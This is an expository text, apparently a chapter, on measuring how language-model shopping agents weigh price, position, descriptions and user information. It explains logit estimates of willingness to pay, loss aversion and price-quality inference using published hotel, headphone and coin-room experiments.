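Models can also respond to decoys, which are options that nobody should choose but that make another option look better. The plainly worse third investment in Buchanan and Foster's experiment was a decoy. Decoys can sway human shoppers too, so in this respect models are more like people than like the textbook chooser, whose choice doesn't change when a bad option is added.

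Special offers are harder to interpret. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, some product pages carried a message such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" or "This product qualifies for free shipping". These and other messages, such as claims of popularity or scarcity, shifted human choices by about 10 percentage points. Agents were generally much more responsive, and their largest responses to messages, prices, ratings or order exceeded 90 points. But a free second item halves the price of each, so an agent could choose the offer without using a reference price. To test whether it uses one, an experimenter could keep the actual price at £3.30 and vary only the crossed-out price beside it. Even then, an agent might take a high former price as a sign of quality.

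### Charges and rewards in the four rooms

Suppose each model in the four-room experiment took its current balance as its reference point. Under the 1992 estimates for people, the charges would have values of about −31.4 for A and −4.1 for D, a difference of 27.3. The rewards would have values of about 1.8 for A and 14.0 for D, a difference of 12.1. The first difference is 2.25 times the second because λ applies only to losses. Loss aversion therefore predicts that charges would drive models away from A more than rewards would.

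The best check uses only letters from A and D, because the two price lists are not mirror images for B and C, which cost 8 coins more than D in one condition and paid 10 coins less than D in the other. The next table shows A's share of the letters that each model read from A and D, calculated from the totals that Tagliabue and Dung published.

| Model | Free entry | Charges | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
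| Opus 4 | 70% | 58% | 52% |
| Sonnet 4 | 81% | 51% | 35% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 53% | 54% | 28% |

Rewards had a larger effect than charges in every model. The difference for Opus 4 could easily be due to chance, but the differences of 16 and 26 points for the other two models are unlikely to be due to chance.

We can work out the λ that these figures would imply if nothing else had differed between the conditions. In the random utility model, the difference in utility between two options is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio in which an agent chooses them. Sonnet 4 read 98 letters from A and 23 from D when entry was free, 38 and 36 under charges, and 25 and 46 under rewards. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.4 lower under charges than under free entry, and 2.1 lower under rewards. Dividing 1.4 by 2.1 gives a λ of about 0.7. Opus 4's λ is also about 0.7, and Sonnet 3.7's is close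 to zero because the charges barely affected its choices.

A λ below 1 would mean that the models gave more weight to gains than to losses, as in some of Marks and Vollberg's ratings. But the conditions differed in other ways.

One difference was how many coins the models held. They had 200 when the charges began and none when the rewards began. Choosing A over D therefore left them with 180 coins instead of 198 under the charges, and 2 instead of 20 under the rewards. An ordinary consumer with no reference point would probably care more about the 18-coin difference under the rewards, because money usually matters more to people who have little of it. Ana, for example, would notice having £2 for the week instead of £20, though she might not notice £18 missing from £200.

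The starting balance also makes it unclear what counted as a loss. The 200 coins were a gift from the program, so a model's reference point might have been zero, which would make whatever remained a gain. Under the same value function, the difference in value between gains of 198 and 180 is about 8.4, less than the 12.1 for the rewards. Prospect theory would then predict the observed result, that rewards matter more. Until we know the reference point, the theory is compatible with either result.

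The other major difference was that models could collect rewards repeatedly. A model could avoid further charges by staying in one room, but it had to keep entering rooms to earn more rewards. The gap between A and D was 18 coins per entry in both conditions, but much more was at stake over a whole session under rewards. Sonnet 3.7 would have earned over 1,000 fewer coins if it had entered A instead of D on each of its 57 or more rewarded entries, while in the cost condition it spent only about 27 coins a session.

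The comparison therefore gives no good evidence for or against loss aversion. It does show that the rewards, as Tagliabue and Dung designed them, disrupted the models' choices more than the charges did, which would matter to anyone planning to reward an AI agent with points.

A fairer comparison could use the structure of Kahneman and Tversky's problems about gifts. Each model would pay or receive coins only once, for the first room it entered after the announcement. In one version, it would start with 200 coins, and entry would cost 20 for A, 10 for B or C, and 2 for D. In the other, it would start with 178 coins, and entry would earn it 2 for A, 12 for B or C, and 20 for D. In both versions, the model would end up with 180 coins if it entered A, 190 for B or C, and 198 for D.

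An agent that counts only final coins, or one that counts every coin as a gain from zero, would choose the same way in both versions. An agent that is loss-averse relative to its stated balance would avoid A more often in the version with charges. A model that didn't care about coins would also choose the same way in both, so the experiment would need a third version with equal fees to check that prices affected choices.

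### What a model could count from

Ana has a reference point when she enters the café because she remembers what coffee cost yesterday and knows how much money is in her purse. A language model normally starts a session with no holdings and no record of past purchases. Its reference point, if it has one, could come from the text in its context window, patterns in the human writing it was trained on, or the role its instructions describe.

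There is good evidence that text in the context window affects a model's choices. In one experiment in *Mimicry without understanding*, GPT-4o decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win it $6 or lose it some other amount. With no other information, its λ was 1.09. When the prompt included the abstract of the analysis that had found strong loss aversion in people, its λ rose to 1.79. With the abstract of the analysis that had found hardly any, it was 1.04. Qwen 2.5's λ moved in the same direction but less, to 1.17 with the first abstract and 1.05 with the second.

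The prompts with abstracts told the models to use only the information provided, so they may have been following that instruction. Another experiment in the same paper did not have this problem. Its prompt described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or keen to gamble, then asked the model for its own decisions. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after reading about loss-averse people and about 0.94 after reading about people who liked to gamble. Changing the invented study's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference. This shows that text can change how heavily a model weighs losses, but not that it can move the reference point itself.

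There is less evidence about patterns that come from human writing. Marks and Vollberg also had ratings from a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which has had pre-training but no post-training. It rated winning £5 at about 41 and losing £5 at about −32, so the tendency to rate gains more strongly than losses probably does not come only from post-training. They suggest it may come from language itself, since people use positive words more often than negative ones. The researchers consider this preliminary because it rests on one base model and an earlier version of the prompts.

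*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models acquire human attitudes to risk by learning human language. It tests this by giving five models choices in realistic scenarios, and also giving them the mathematics of the decision without any natural language. If a bias comes from the way people write about gains and losses, it should weaken when the words are removed.

Roles seem to have a smaller and less predictable effect. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 became less loss-averse when it played a teenager, and slightly less when it played a senior citizen. When it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or middle-aged people. Bini and colleagues found that asking models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of textbook answers about preferences by 4.3 percentage points, while asking them to think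 as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points.

Experiments could separate these sources by changing one at a time. If the stated balance sets the reference point, the versions with 200 and 178 coins should produce different choices. If expectations set it, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, a model told at the start of a session that entry will cost 20 coins should be more willing to pay than one told after four free letters, even though the balance and the price are the same.

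Researchers could test whether a model is repeating what it has read by replacing the 1,000 and 2,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with unfamiliar amounts and an unfamiliar story. A model that changes its choice between the gain and loss versions only when given the original wording has probably learned the well-known answer. Running the new problems on a base model and its post-trained version would then show whether any remaining effect arose before or during post-training. Researchers could test the influence of a role by keeping every number the same and changing only whether the model is spending its own coins, a customer's or an employer's.

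The answers may well overlap. A stated balance might act as a reference point only because people write about money that way, and a role might change which of those patterns the model follows. For a shopping agent, the most useful test is probably to vary the usual price it is told. Ana could tell the agent that she usually pays £3 for coffee, and a researcher could check whether it is then more reluctant to pay £3.30 than an otherwise identical agent whose user usually pays £3.60.

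## Measuring price sensitivity and willingness to pay

To find out whether a shopping agent is more reluctant to pay £3.30 when buying for one user than for another, a researcher must measure how strongly price affects its choices. Economists usually estimate this with the logit model, which they have used since the 1970s to study how people choose between products or ways of getting to work.

### The random utility model

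Suppose Ana passes two cafés each morning. They sell the same coffee, but one has window seats and charges a little more. Ana usually goes to that one, though not always. The random utility model accounts for this by splitting the utility of each option into two parts:

utility = V + ε

V depends on things the researcher can observe, such as the seats and the price. ε (epsilon) stands for everything else, such as Ana's mood or the length of the queue, and the researcher treats it as random. Each morning, Ana picks the café with the higher total of V and ε.

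In the simplest version, V is a weighted sum. For Ana, let it be

V = 2 × seat − 4 × price,

where "seat" is 1 for a café with window seats and 0 for one without, and the price is in pounds. Economists call the weights, here 2 and −4, coefficients.

To turn V into probabilities, the researcher has to assume something about how ε varies. The conditional logit model, which McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, introduced, uses a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The gap between two independent draws from that curve follows a simple formula, and as a result the chance of choosing A over B has the same form as for a language model choosing between two tokens at a temperature of 1:

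P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

With more than two options, the chance of choosing A is e^(V_A) divided by the sum of the same expression for every option.

If neither café has window seats and one charges 20p more, its V is 0.8 lower and Ana chooses it 31 per cent of the time. If only the more expensive café has window seats, its V is 1.2 higher and she chooses it 77 per cent of the time. If that café charges 50p more instead, the seats and the price cancel out and she chooses it half the time. Her willingness to pay for a window seat is therefore 50p, which is the seat coefficient divided by the price coefficient with its sign reversed (2 ÷ 4).

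A researcher has to infer price sensitivity from choices, by recording many of them at different prices and finding the coefficients that make them most likely. This procedure produces coefficients whether or not the chooser weighs the options. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that researchers could use or misuse the logit model "without reference to choice theoretic foundations".

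### Temperature as noise

Buchanan and Foster point out that the usual way of sampling from a language model gives exactly the same probabilities as adding a random Gumbel number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The scores therefore correspond to V, and the temperature sets the size of the noise.

In studies of people, researchers can't observe V and have to make assumptions about the noise. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though, so researchers can read its scores directly and know how much noise the temperature adds.

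Suppose an agent buys coffee for Ana, and its scores match her coefficients. The table shows what a researcher would measure from the agent's choices at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Price coefficient | Seat coefficient | Willingness to pay for a seat | Chance of paying 20p more for the same coffee | Chance of paying 20p more to get a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8 | 4 | 50p | 17% | 92% |
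| 1 | −4 | 2 | 50p | 31% | 77% |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 50p | 40% | 65% |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 halves both coefficients. Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that the agent had become half as sensitive to price, although its scores are the same. Willingness to pay stays at 50p because it is the ratio of the two coefficients. Buchanan and Foster's measure of risk aversion is also a ratio of two coefficients, so it doesn't depend on the temperature either.

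People also differ in how noisy their choices are. A shopper who chooses more haphazardly than another will have smaller coefficients on everything, including price, even if both would make the same trade-offs. Economists call the overall size of a person's coefficients their scale, and Hess and Train (2017) discuss differences in scale as a form of correlation between coefficients.

The match with the sampling rule is exact only when the choice is a single token. If a model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every token of that reasoning, and different reasoning can lead to different scores for the final answer, so doubling the temperature would not necessarily halve the coefficients.

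### Twenty-eight models booking hotels

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, used the logit model to compare how 28 language models from eight companies booked hotel rooms. He collected profiles of 179 real hotels in New York, with prices from $45 to $1,650 a night. In each task, a model chose one of two or three hotels, given details such as the star rating, neighbourhood, review score, cancellation terms and price. Every model did each of the 3,600 tasks twice, with the hotels in a different order the second time.

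The four-room experiment could not measure price sensitivity because each room had only one entry fee. Each time a hotel appeared, Kireyev drew a new price for it from its real range, so he could estimate the effect of price separately from other differences between the hotels.

The analysis used the logarithm of the price, so the coefficient describes the effect of percentage differences in price. Among the models that responded to price, the coefficients ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. Gemma 3 1B and Phi-2 hardly responded.

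These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. If two hotels are alike on everything the logit model includes, except that one costs 10 per cent more, the chance of booking the more expensive one is

1 ÷ (1 + 1.1^b),

where b is the price coefficient without its minus sign. This gives about 34 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 49 per cent for Qwen3 30B-A3B, which is almost a coin toss.

The logit model predicts that GPT-5.4, the most price-sensitive of the 28 models, would choose a hotel that costs 10 per cent more 34 per cent of the time, even when the two hotels are otherwise equal in the logit model. Kireyev ran the models at a temperature of zero, so almost none of this noise comes from sampling. Most of it comes from what the logit model leaves out or gets wrong, such as a hotel's name or a preference that doesn't fit a weighted sum. The 34 per cent therefore describes many pairs of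 hotels that are equal apart from price in the logit model but may differ in other ways that affect GPT-5.4's choice. It does not mean that GPT-5.4 would pay 10 per cent more for the same room on one night in three.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested models on simpler products, using pairs of headphones matched on rating, number of reviews and specifications. When one option cost 10 per cent more and nothing else favoured it, GPT-4o chose it about 1 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 35 per cent and Amazon's Nova Micro 44 per cent. GPT-4o's figure is much lower than GPT-5.4's, but GPT-4o is the older model, so the difference probably reflects the simpler comparison more than greater price sensitivity. A price coefficient is therefore specific to the set of options as well as to the model.

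With logarithmic prices, the price elasticity of an option's chance of being chosen is the price coefficient multiplied by the chance that the model chooses something else. For one of two evenly matched hotels, GPT-5.4's elasticity is −7.02 × 0.5, or about −3.5. For one product among many, the elasticity is close to the coefficient. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports such elasticities for three models choosing from pages of eight products. They ranged from −1.6 to −2.2, similar to estimates for people choosing between brands.

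### Models that take the first listing

Five of Kireyev's 28 models, all small open-weight ones such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, booked whichever hotel was shown first in 88 to 100 per cent of their choices. Because he showed the hotels in both orders, these models chose each hotel about half the time, so anyone who looked only at the totals would think they were indifferent between the hotels.

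Kireyev excluded the five models from his preference estimates. Raising the temperature to 0.7 did not help. Four of them still chose the first hotel at least 89 per cent of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, dropped to 52 per cent, but its choices were then almost unrelated to the hotels' features.

The habit of always choosing the first option seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Llama 3.2 3B's choices depended on the hotels in Kireyev's experiment, but it always chose the first option in a different hotel experiment, reported in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). A model may therefore pass a check for this habit with one prompt and fail it with another.

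Larger models often show weaker position effects, and the logit model can express these as a change in price, using the same method as for Ana's window seat. According to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, moving a product from the second row of the page to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but an increase of only 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

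Buecheler and colleagues found much lower values in their simpler comparisons of two products. Appearing first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price for the price-sensitive models they tested, and 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini. For Nova Micro it was worth more than 80 per cent, but this is mainly because price hardly affected its choices, so even a small advantage could offset a large price difference.

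The direction of the order effect also varies between models. In the shopping experiment by Cherep and colleagues, being viewed first raised a product's chance of being chosen by 89 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A correction that works for one model could increase the bias in another, so the safest approach is to show every pair in both orders.

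### Decisiveness and taste

A larger price coefficient can mean that a model gives price more weight relative to other features, or that its choices follow all the features more consistently, which is called decisiveness. To separate the two, Kireyev divided each model's coefficient for the guest review score by its price coefficient. The result is the model's willingness to pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale. Because he used logarithmic prices, a dollar matters less on an expensive room than on a cheap one, so he calculated the value for a $250 room.

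The table shows six of the more price-sensitive models. The third column uses the same formula as before.

| Model | Price coefficient | Chance of booking a hotel that costs 10% more | Willingness to pay for one review point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | 34% | $107 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5.71 | 37% | $68 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | −5.68 | 37% | $119 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | 39% | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | 39% | $222 |
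| Gemma 3 27B | −4.38 | 40% | $210 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini react almost equally to a 10 per cent price difference, but GPT-5.4 Mini would pay about 60 per cent more than Claude Haiku 4.5 for a better review score. GPT-5.4 has the largest price coefficient, yet Gemma 2 9B favours cheaper options more strongly. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model, Nano, would pay $500 for a review point, almost five times as much as the largest.

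Across 20 models with reliable estimates, willingness to pay ranged from $68 to $1,071, with Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini the highest. These amounts are rates for small improvements and become misleading for large ones. The logarithmic formula can instead give the price at which a model would be indifferent between a $250 room and one with a full extra point. By this calculation, GPT-5.4 would pay $134 more, not $107, and Phi-4 Mini would pay almost $18,000 more, although no hotel in the experiment cost over $1,650. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the amounts.

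The average price a model pays depends on both its decisiveness and its taste, since a model that chose at random would sometimes book expensive rooms. In the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 paid an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini paid $393. Among the most decisive models, the averages still ranged from $247 to $346, so most of the spread remains when choices are less noisy.

Kireyev then compared the estimates with a public index of the models' general capability. Among the 18 models that the index covered and that had not chosen by position alone, more capable models were more decisive (correlation of 0.63) and had larger price coefficients (0.71). He found no significant relationship between capability and willingness to pay.

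The first finding is better supported than the second. With 18 models, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.47 in size to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship with willingness to pay could easily have gone undetected. But the differences within the GPT-5.4 family are large enough to show that a user can't assume a smaller version of a model will spend money the same way as the larger one.

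Nearly all these valuations look high compared with people's. Kireyev converted estimates from several studies of human bookings and hotel prices into the value of one review point for a $250 room, and most ranged from $0 to $61. The median for the models was $269. The comparison is rough, since the human studies measured different things and nobody has given people Kireyev's tasks. Kireyev also suggests that part of the gap may exist because people spend their own money.

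### What models would pay for a hotel club

Reusens and colleagues borrowed the design of their experiment from a 2015 study of guests' preferences at a Hong Kong hotel, so models can be compared more closely with people. Rooms differed in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. They generated all 480 possible rooms and paired them at random into 240 choices. They told each model that it was an assistant to a user who relied on it to make all decisions.

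Features measured in different units are hard to compare, so Reusens and colleagues first divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varied between rooms. They then converted the result back into money:

willingness to pay = (feature coefficient ÷ price coefficient) × (standard deviation of price ÷ standard deviation of the feature)

GPT-4o's coefficients were 3.72 for club access and 3.12 for price, with the price coefficient treated as a positive number. The standard deviation was HK$565.70 for price and 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms had. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access was therefore 3.72 ÷ 3.12 × 565.70 ÷ 0.5, or HK$1,349.

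Gemini 3.1 Pro's coefficient for the club was 9.94, more than twice as large. But its price coefficient was larger still, at 13.25, so its willingness to pay for the club was only HK$849. Gemini's choices were more decisive, so comparing the club coefficients alone would wrongly suggest that it placed a higher value on the club.

The table gives estimates in Hong Kong dollars from the first set of choices.

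| Feature | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 116 | 264 | 511 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,349 | 849 | 1,874 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 304 | 165 | 325 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 377 | 128 | 1,287 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 712 | 439 | 1,616 |

A high willingness to pay for a feature can come from a strong preference for it or from low price sensitivity. All three models would pay more than people for the club and a refundable booking but less for the view. Lower price sensitivity alone should raise every amount, so the models seem to differ from people in their preferences as well as in their price sensitivity.

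Some of the estimates are unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from 116 to 365, while Llama's fell from 511 to 193. The club values changed less, to 1,473 for GPT-4o and 725 for Gemini. Llama's original club value of 1,874 is also larger than any of the price differences tested, none of which exceeded HK$1,600, so price alone would rarely have led Llama to give up the club, but the exact amount is an extrapolation.

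Part of the club's value came from its description. The prompt described the club as including breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, while most other features had only a few words. When the researchers removed that description, the club's value fell by about half for all three models. When they added a longer description of the harbour view, with famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, the view's value roughly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama.

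Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this by writing longer descriptions. The worry is reasonable, but the longer texts also contained more information. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not, and a view with sunsets is presumably better than one without. Measuring the effect of length alone would require longer texts that add no information.

Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of one product until a model chose it only half the time, which gives the price premium that a selling point can offset. When one pair of headphones was described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22 per cent for the first, although the two statements are equivalent. Restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect. Rewording can therefore greatly increase a model's willingness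 to pay without adding information, but not all rewording does.

### When one attribute decides

Willingness to pay assumes that a chooser will trade one thing for another. The experiment by Cherep and colleagues suggests that shopping agents don't always do this.

Across more than 80,000 trials, the researchers measured how much more likely a product was to be chosen when it was cheaper. In ordinary pairs, where ratings also differed, 13 of the 17 models significantly favoured the cheaper product, by 15 to 34 percentage points. Thirty people who made the same kind of choices favoured it by about 9 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

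When the researchers chose pairs with identical ratings, the effect of price grew much larger for most models. It rose from 15 to 83 points for OpenAI's o3 and from 30 to 93 for Llama 4 Maverick, but fell from 33 to 20 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the prices matched as well, the effect largely disappeared, which shows that the agents had been responding to the prices themselves.

The logit model predicts part of this increase. When two products differ only in price, even a modest dislike of high prices can determine the choice. But Cherep and colleagues found that widening the price gap by doubling the price had only a modest effect. They suggest that agents follow a hierarchy of rules, such as choosing the higher-rated product and using price only to break a tie.

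An agent that strictly followed such a rule would have no willingness to pay for a better rating in the usual sense, since no price would make it accept a lower one. If it also made occasional mistakes, the logit model would still produce a figure, but the figure would depend heavily on which prices and ratings the researcher had included. Researchers can check for this by keeping the difference in ratings fixed and raising the price of the better product step by step, since an agent that makes trade-offs should at some point switch to the cheaper one.

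Reusens and colleagues observed the opposite rule, choosing on price alone, when they described the user as a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible". Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the cheaper room every time. The researchers could not estimate a willingness to pay because price predicted every choice perfectly.

### Whose preference the numbers describe

A measured willingness to pay could reflect the model's own default, its guess about what the user wants, or an instruction. The experiments differ in how easily each of these could affect the result. Kireyev told the model "You are booking a hotel room" and mentioned no user. Reusens and colleagues had the model act for a user but gave it no information about that user, and Buecheler and colleagues had theirs make a recommendation to "a customer".

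Buecheler and colleagues decline to call their price premiums willingness to pay, arguing that this would require at least a specified user and a budget. The same caution applies to the other experiments, because a model that books an expensive room for an unknown user gives up nothing and may be guessing that most travellers like comfort.

Even Kireyev's prompt doesn't fully isolate a model's default. A model trained on human writing might treat "You are booking a hotel room" as a request to choose as a typical traveller would. A researcher could test this by asking the same model to predict which hotel a typical guest would book. If its predictions implied the same willingness to pay as its own bookings, the researcher would have little reason to credit it with a separate preference.

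Information about the user can change the estimates greatly. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. GPT-4o's value for the club rose from HK$1,349 to HK$12,730, and Gemini's from HK$849 to HK$92,562. These figures are so large because they are calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, which was close to zero. Price had largely stopped affecting the models' choices, which is sensible given what they had been told.

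Past choices had a similar effect. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of the club rose more than sixfold for Llama, eightfold for GPT-4o and tenfold for Gemini. Three cheap choices lowered it for all three models. A single cheap choice was less reliable, and made GPT-4o value most features more highly. (With the business traveller and the expensive examples together, Gemini even began to favour higher prices.)

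However, three expensive bookings may be weak evidence of how much a user cares about price. If Ana chose the pricier room each time because it was closer to her meetings, an agent would be wrong to conclude that she doesn't mind high prices. The experiment shows that models use past choices, but not whether they interpret them correctly. To test that, researchers would need users whose willingness to pay they already knew.

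Models can also misread a plain description of a client. Kireyev asked six models to book for a "value-conscious" client, and all six became willing to pay more for a better review score. The amount rose from $70 to $215 for Gemma 2 9B and from $212 to $427 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Perhaps the models took the phrase to mean a client who wants good quality for the price. A client who wanted to save money would have been better served by an agent given no description of her.

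Explicit instructions about price change agents' choices, but often too strongly. Cherep and colleagues found that a statement such as "The user is on a tight budget" made the agent favour price and largely ignore other considerations, rather than moderately increasing the weight it gave to price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an instruction to put price first had a milder effect. It also reduced the influence of an "Overall Pick" badge, though some position bias remained.

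Ana might get better results by telling the agent how much extra she would pay for a feature, for example up to £10 more for a refundable booking. A researcher could then offer the agent refundable rooms at premiums of £5, £10 and £15 to see when it stops choosing them. If it stops near £10, the measured willingness to pay is Ana's. But if the agent still stops at the same premium when Ana changes her limit to £5 or £20, the measurement reflects the model's default or its idea of what travellers generally want.

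## When a higher price makes an option more attractive

People and models usually choose an option less often when it costs more. But a high price can make an option look better. If Ana sees two unfamiliar bottles of wine at £6 and £15, she may take the £15 bottle because she assumes it is the better wine.

Cost can therefore signal value in two ways. An observer who sees Ana pay £15 for a wine infers that she values it, while Ana infers from the £15 price that the wine is good. Every access-cost experiment, from the mink's weighted doors to the rooms that charged coins, relies on the observer's inference. Ana's inference, known as price-quality inference, undermines the observer's. If the price helped persuade her, and she might have ignored the same bottle at £6, then it was not only a deterrent that her liking for the wine outweighed.

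Contrafreeloading raises a different problem because an animal may enjoy the work itself, whereas the £15 price attracts Ana only because of what she infers from it.

### Judging by price and paying for display

In 1944, the economist Tibor Scitovsky discussed the habit of judging quality by price. The habit is often reasonable, because buyers can't test most products before they pay, and price is a useful guide where better products usually cost more. When buyers judge this way, a shop can lose customers by cutting a price.

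Price can change how much people enjoy something. In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave 20 people three wines but told them there were five, each with its own price. The researchers presented a $5 wine at both $5 and $45, and a $90 wine at both $90 and $10. People rated each of these two wines as more pleasant at its higher price.

A Veblen good is something people want more as its price rises, because owning it displays wealth. The name comes from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wrote about such spending in 1899. A buyer may want an expensive handbag because other people know what it costs, even if she thinks a cheap one is just as well made. Price-quality inference doesn't depend on an audience, so Ana might choose the £15 wine even to drink alone.

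### A model with two price effects

A small addition to the random utility model separates liking from the two effects of price:

U = v + s(p) − λp

- v is how much the chooser likes the option, apart from its price.
- s(p) is the extra quality the chooser infers from the price p.
- λ is the weight the chooser puts on money. (It has nothing to do with the λ for loss aversion.)

A hypothetical agent is choosing between two rooms of letters that it likes equally, so v is 1 for both. Room A costs 20 coins to enter and room D costs 2. For each coin of the fee, the agent infers 0.15 units of quality and subtracts 0.10 units for giving up the coin.

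U(A) = 1 + 0.15 × 20 − 0.10 × 20 = 2.0

U(D) = 1 + 0.15 × 2 − 0.10 × 2 = 1.1

A lead of 0.9 gives A 71 per cent of the choices under the logit formula. Suppose an observer knows that a coin is worth 0.10 units to the agent but overlooks s(p). She infers from A's share that the agent prefers it by 0.9 units even though it costs 18 more coins, or 1.8 units. She therefore concludes that the agent likes A's letters 2.7 units more than D's, when the true difference is zero.

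Swapping the fees would expose this mistake, because the agent would then choose D 71 per cent of the time. But changing prices can't reveal how much quality the agent infers from a price and how much it minds paying. If s(p) is a straight line, σp, the formula becomes

U = v + (σ − λ)p.

The agent's choices depend only on the difference between σ and λ, which here is 0.05 per coin. An agent with a σ of 0.05 that placed no value on coins would make the same choices.

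The problem also affects buyers who favour low prices. Ana's price coefficient in the café example was −4, and her willingness to pay for a window seat was 50p. That coefficient could mean that she puts a weight of 4 on each pound and infers nothing about quality from the price, or that she puts a weight of 6 on each pound and infers 2 units of quality from each extra pound. In the second case, if she knew that both cafés served the same coffee, she would pay only 33p for the seat (2 ÷ 6).

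### Hotels that may be too cheap

Price-quality inference is easier to detect when s(p) is curved. If a buyer distrusts very low prices but infers little from the difference between $300 and $400, utility rises with price at first and then falls.

Kireyev found this pattern in several of the models that booked hotels. Besides estimating one price coefficient for each model, he sorted prices into ten groups and estimated the utility of each group relative to the cheapest. The rise was clearest in GPT-5.4 Nano, for which the second-cheapest group had a utility 0.62 higher than the cheapest. If two hotels were otherwise equal in the logit model, Nano would choose one from the second-cheapest group over one from the cheapest about 65 per cent of the time. Nano is also among the eight most price-sensitive models in the experiment, so its single price coefficient does not show this rise.

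Kireyev calls the pattern "consistent with price-as-quality-signal inference" and notes that a seller would benefit from not being the cheapest. The pattern could also come from differences between the hotels, because he drew each price from the hotel's own range, so only the cheaper hotels could appear in the bottom group. If Nano chose those hotels less often because of something the logit model left out, such as their names, that would look like an effect of price. A better test would offer Nano the same hotel at $60 and at $110, against the same rival.

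A flat response to price is ambiguous too. The choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B hardly changed with price below about $200 a night. The models may have ignored price in that range, or the extra quality they inferred from a higher price may have roughly cancelled the extra cost.

### Positive price coefficients

When Reusens and colleagues ran their hotel experiment on smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found positive price coefficients, which imply a preference for paying more. This is weak evidence that the models inferred quality from price, because they also tended to choose whichever room came first, and the logit model explained little of their behaviour. The sign of the coefficient may have depended on which rooms happened to be listed first.

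Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices normally fitted the logit model well, but its price coefficient became positive when Reusens and colleagues combined the company-paid business trip with the three expensive past choices. The usual formula then gave a negative willingness to pay for every feature, which would mean that Gemini accepted a harbour view only at a discount. They did not report these values because the values had no sensible meaning.

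The effect of the business trip alone helps to explain this result. If the company pays for everything, λ should be close to zero, and Gemini should prefer expensive rooms if it infers quality from price. But when Gemini was given only that information, its price coefficient was close to zero and still negative. It apparently inferred little quality from price, perhaps because the descriptions already listed what each room offered.

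The coefficient became positive only when the researchers added the three past choices. Gemini may have inferred that this user likes expensive rooms, or it may have continued the pattern in those choices. Either way, it was probably using price to predict the user's choice rather than to judge the room.

### Prices when the description covers quality

Models seem to prefer lower prices when the text already describes quality in detail. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) created five versions of each of 100 products, without brand names, so that price and described quality rose together. They then kept the descriptions fixed and raised the price of the better version to as much as double. A higher price made that version less attractive to all ten models whose price sensitivity they could measure.

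Doubling the price of the better version relative to the standard one reduced its share of choices by an average of 15 percentage points, while doubling its relative quality score raised its share by 44 points. The smaller effect of price could mean that the models cared little about money, or that they cared more but also inferred some quality from price. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it shows only that λ outweighed s(p).

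Models also chose the better version about three and a half times as often when the prompt presented it as a treat after a small reward as when it described an ordinary, practical purchase. Sun and colleagues were testing a theory that people buying a treat pay more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes, so a model that buys the expensive jam as a treat has not necessarily become less sensitive to its price.

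### What else a model infers from a price

The most direct evidence that models infer other details from prices comes from an experiment on groceries. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) told GPT-4o mini the current price of a product and asked it to fill in a missing detail. They used 40 products and 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired.

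The answer about expiry dates resembles price-quality inference, since fresher food is usually better. The other two answers show that a model can infer more than quality from a price. For example, a customer who thinks rival products are also expensive has less reason to refuse a high price, whatever she thinks of the product.

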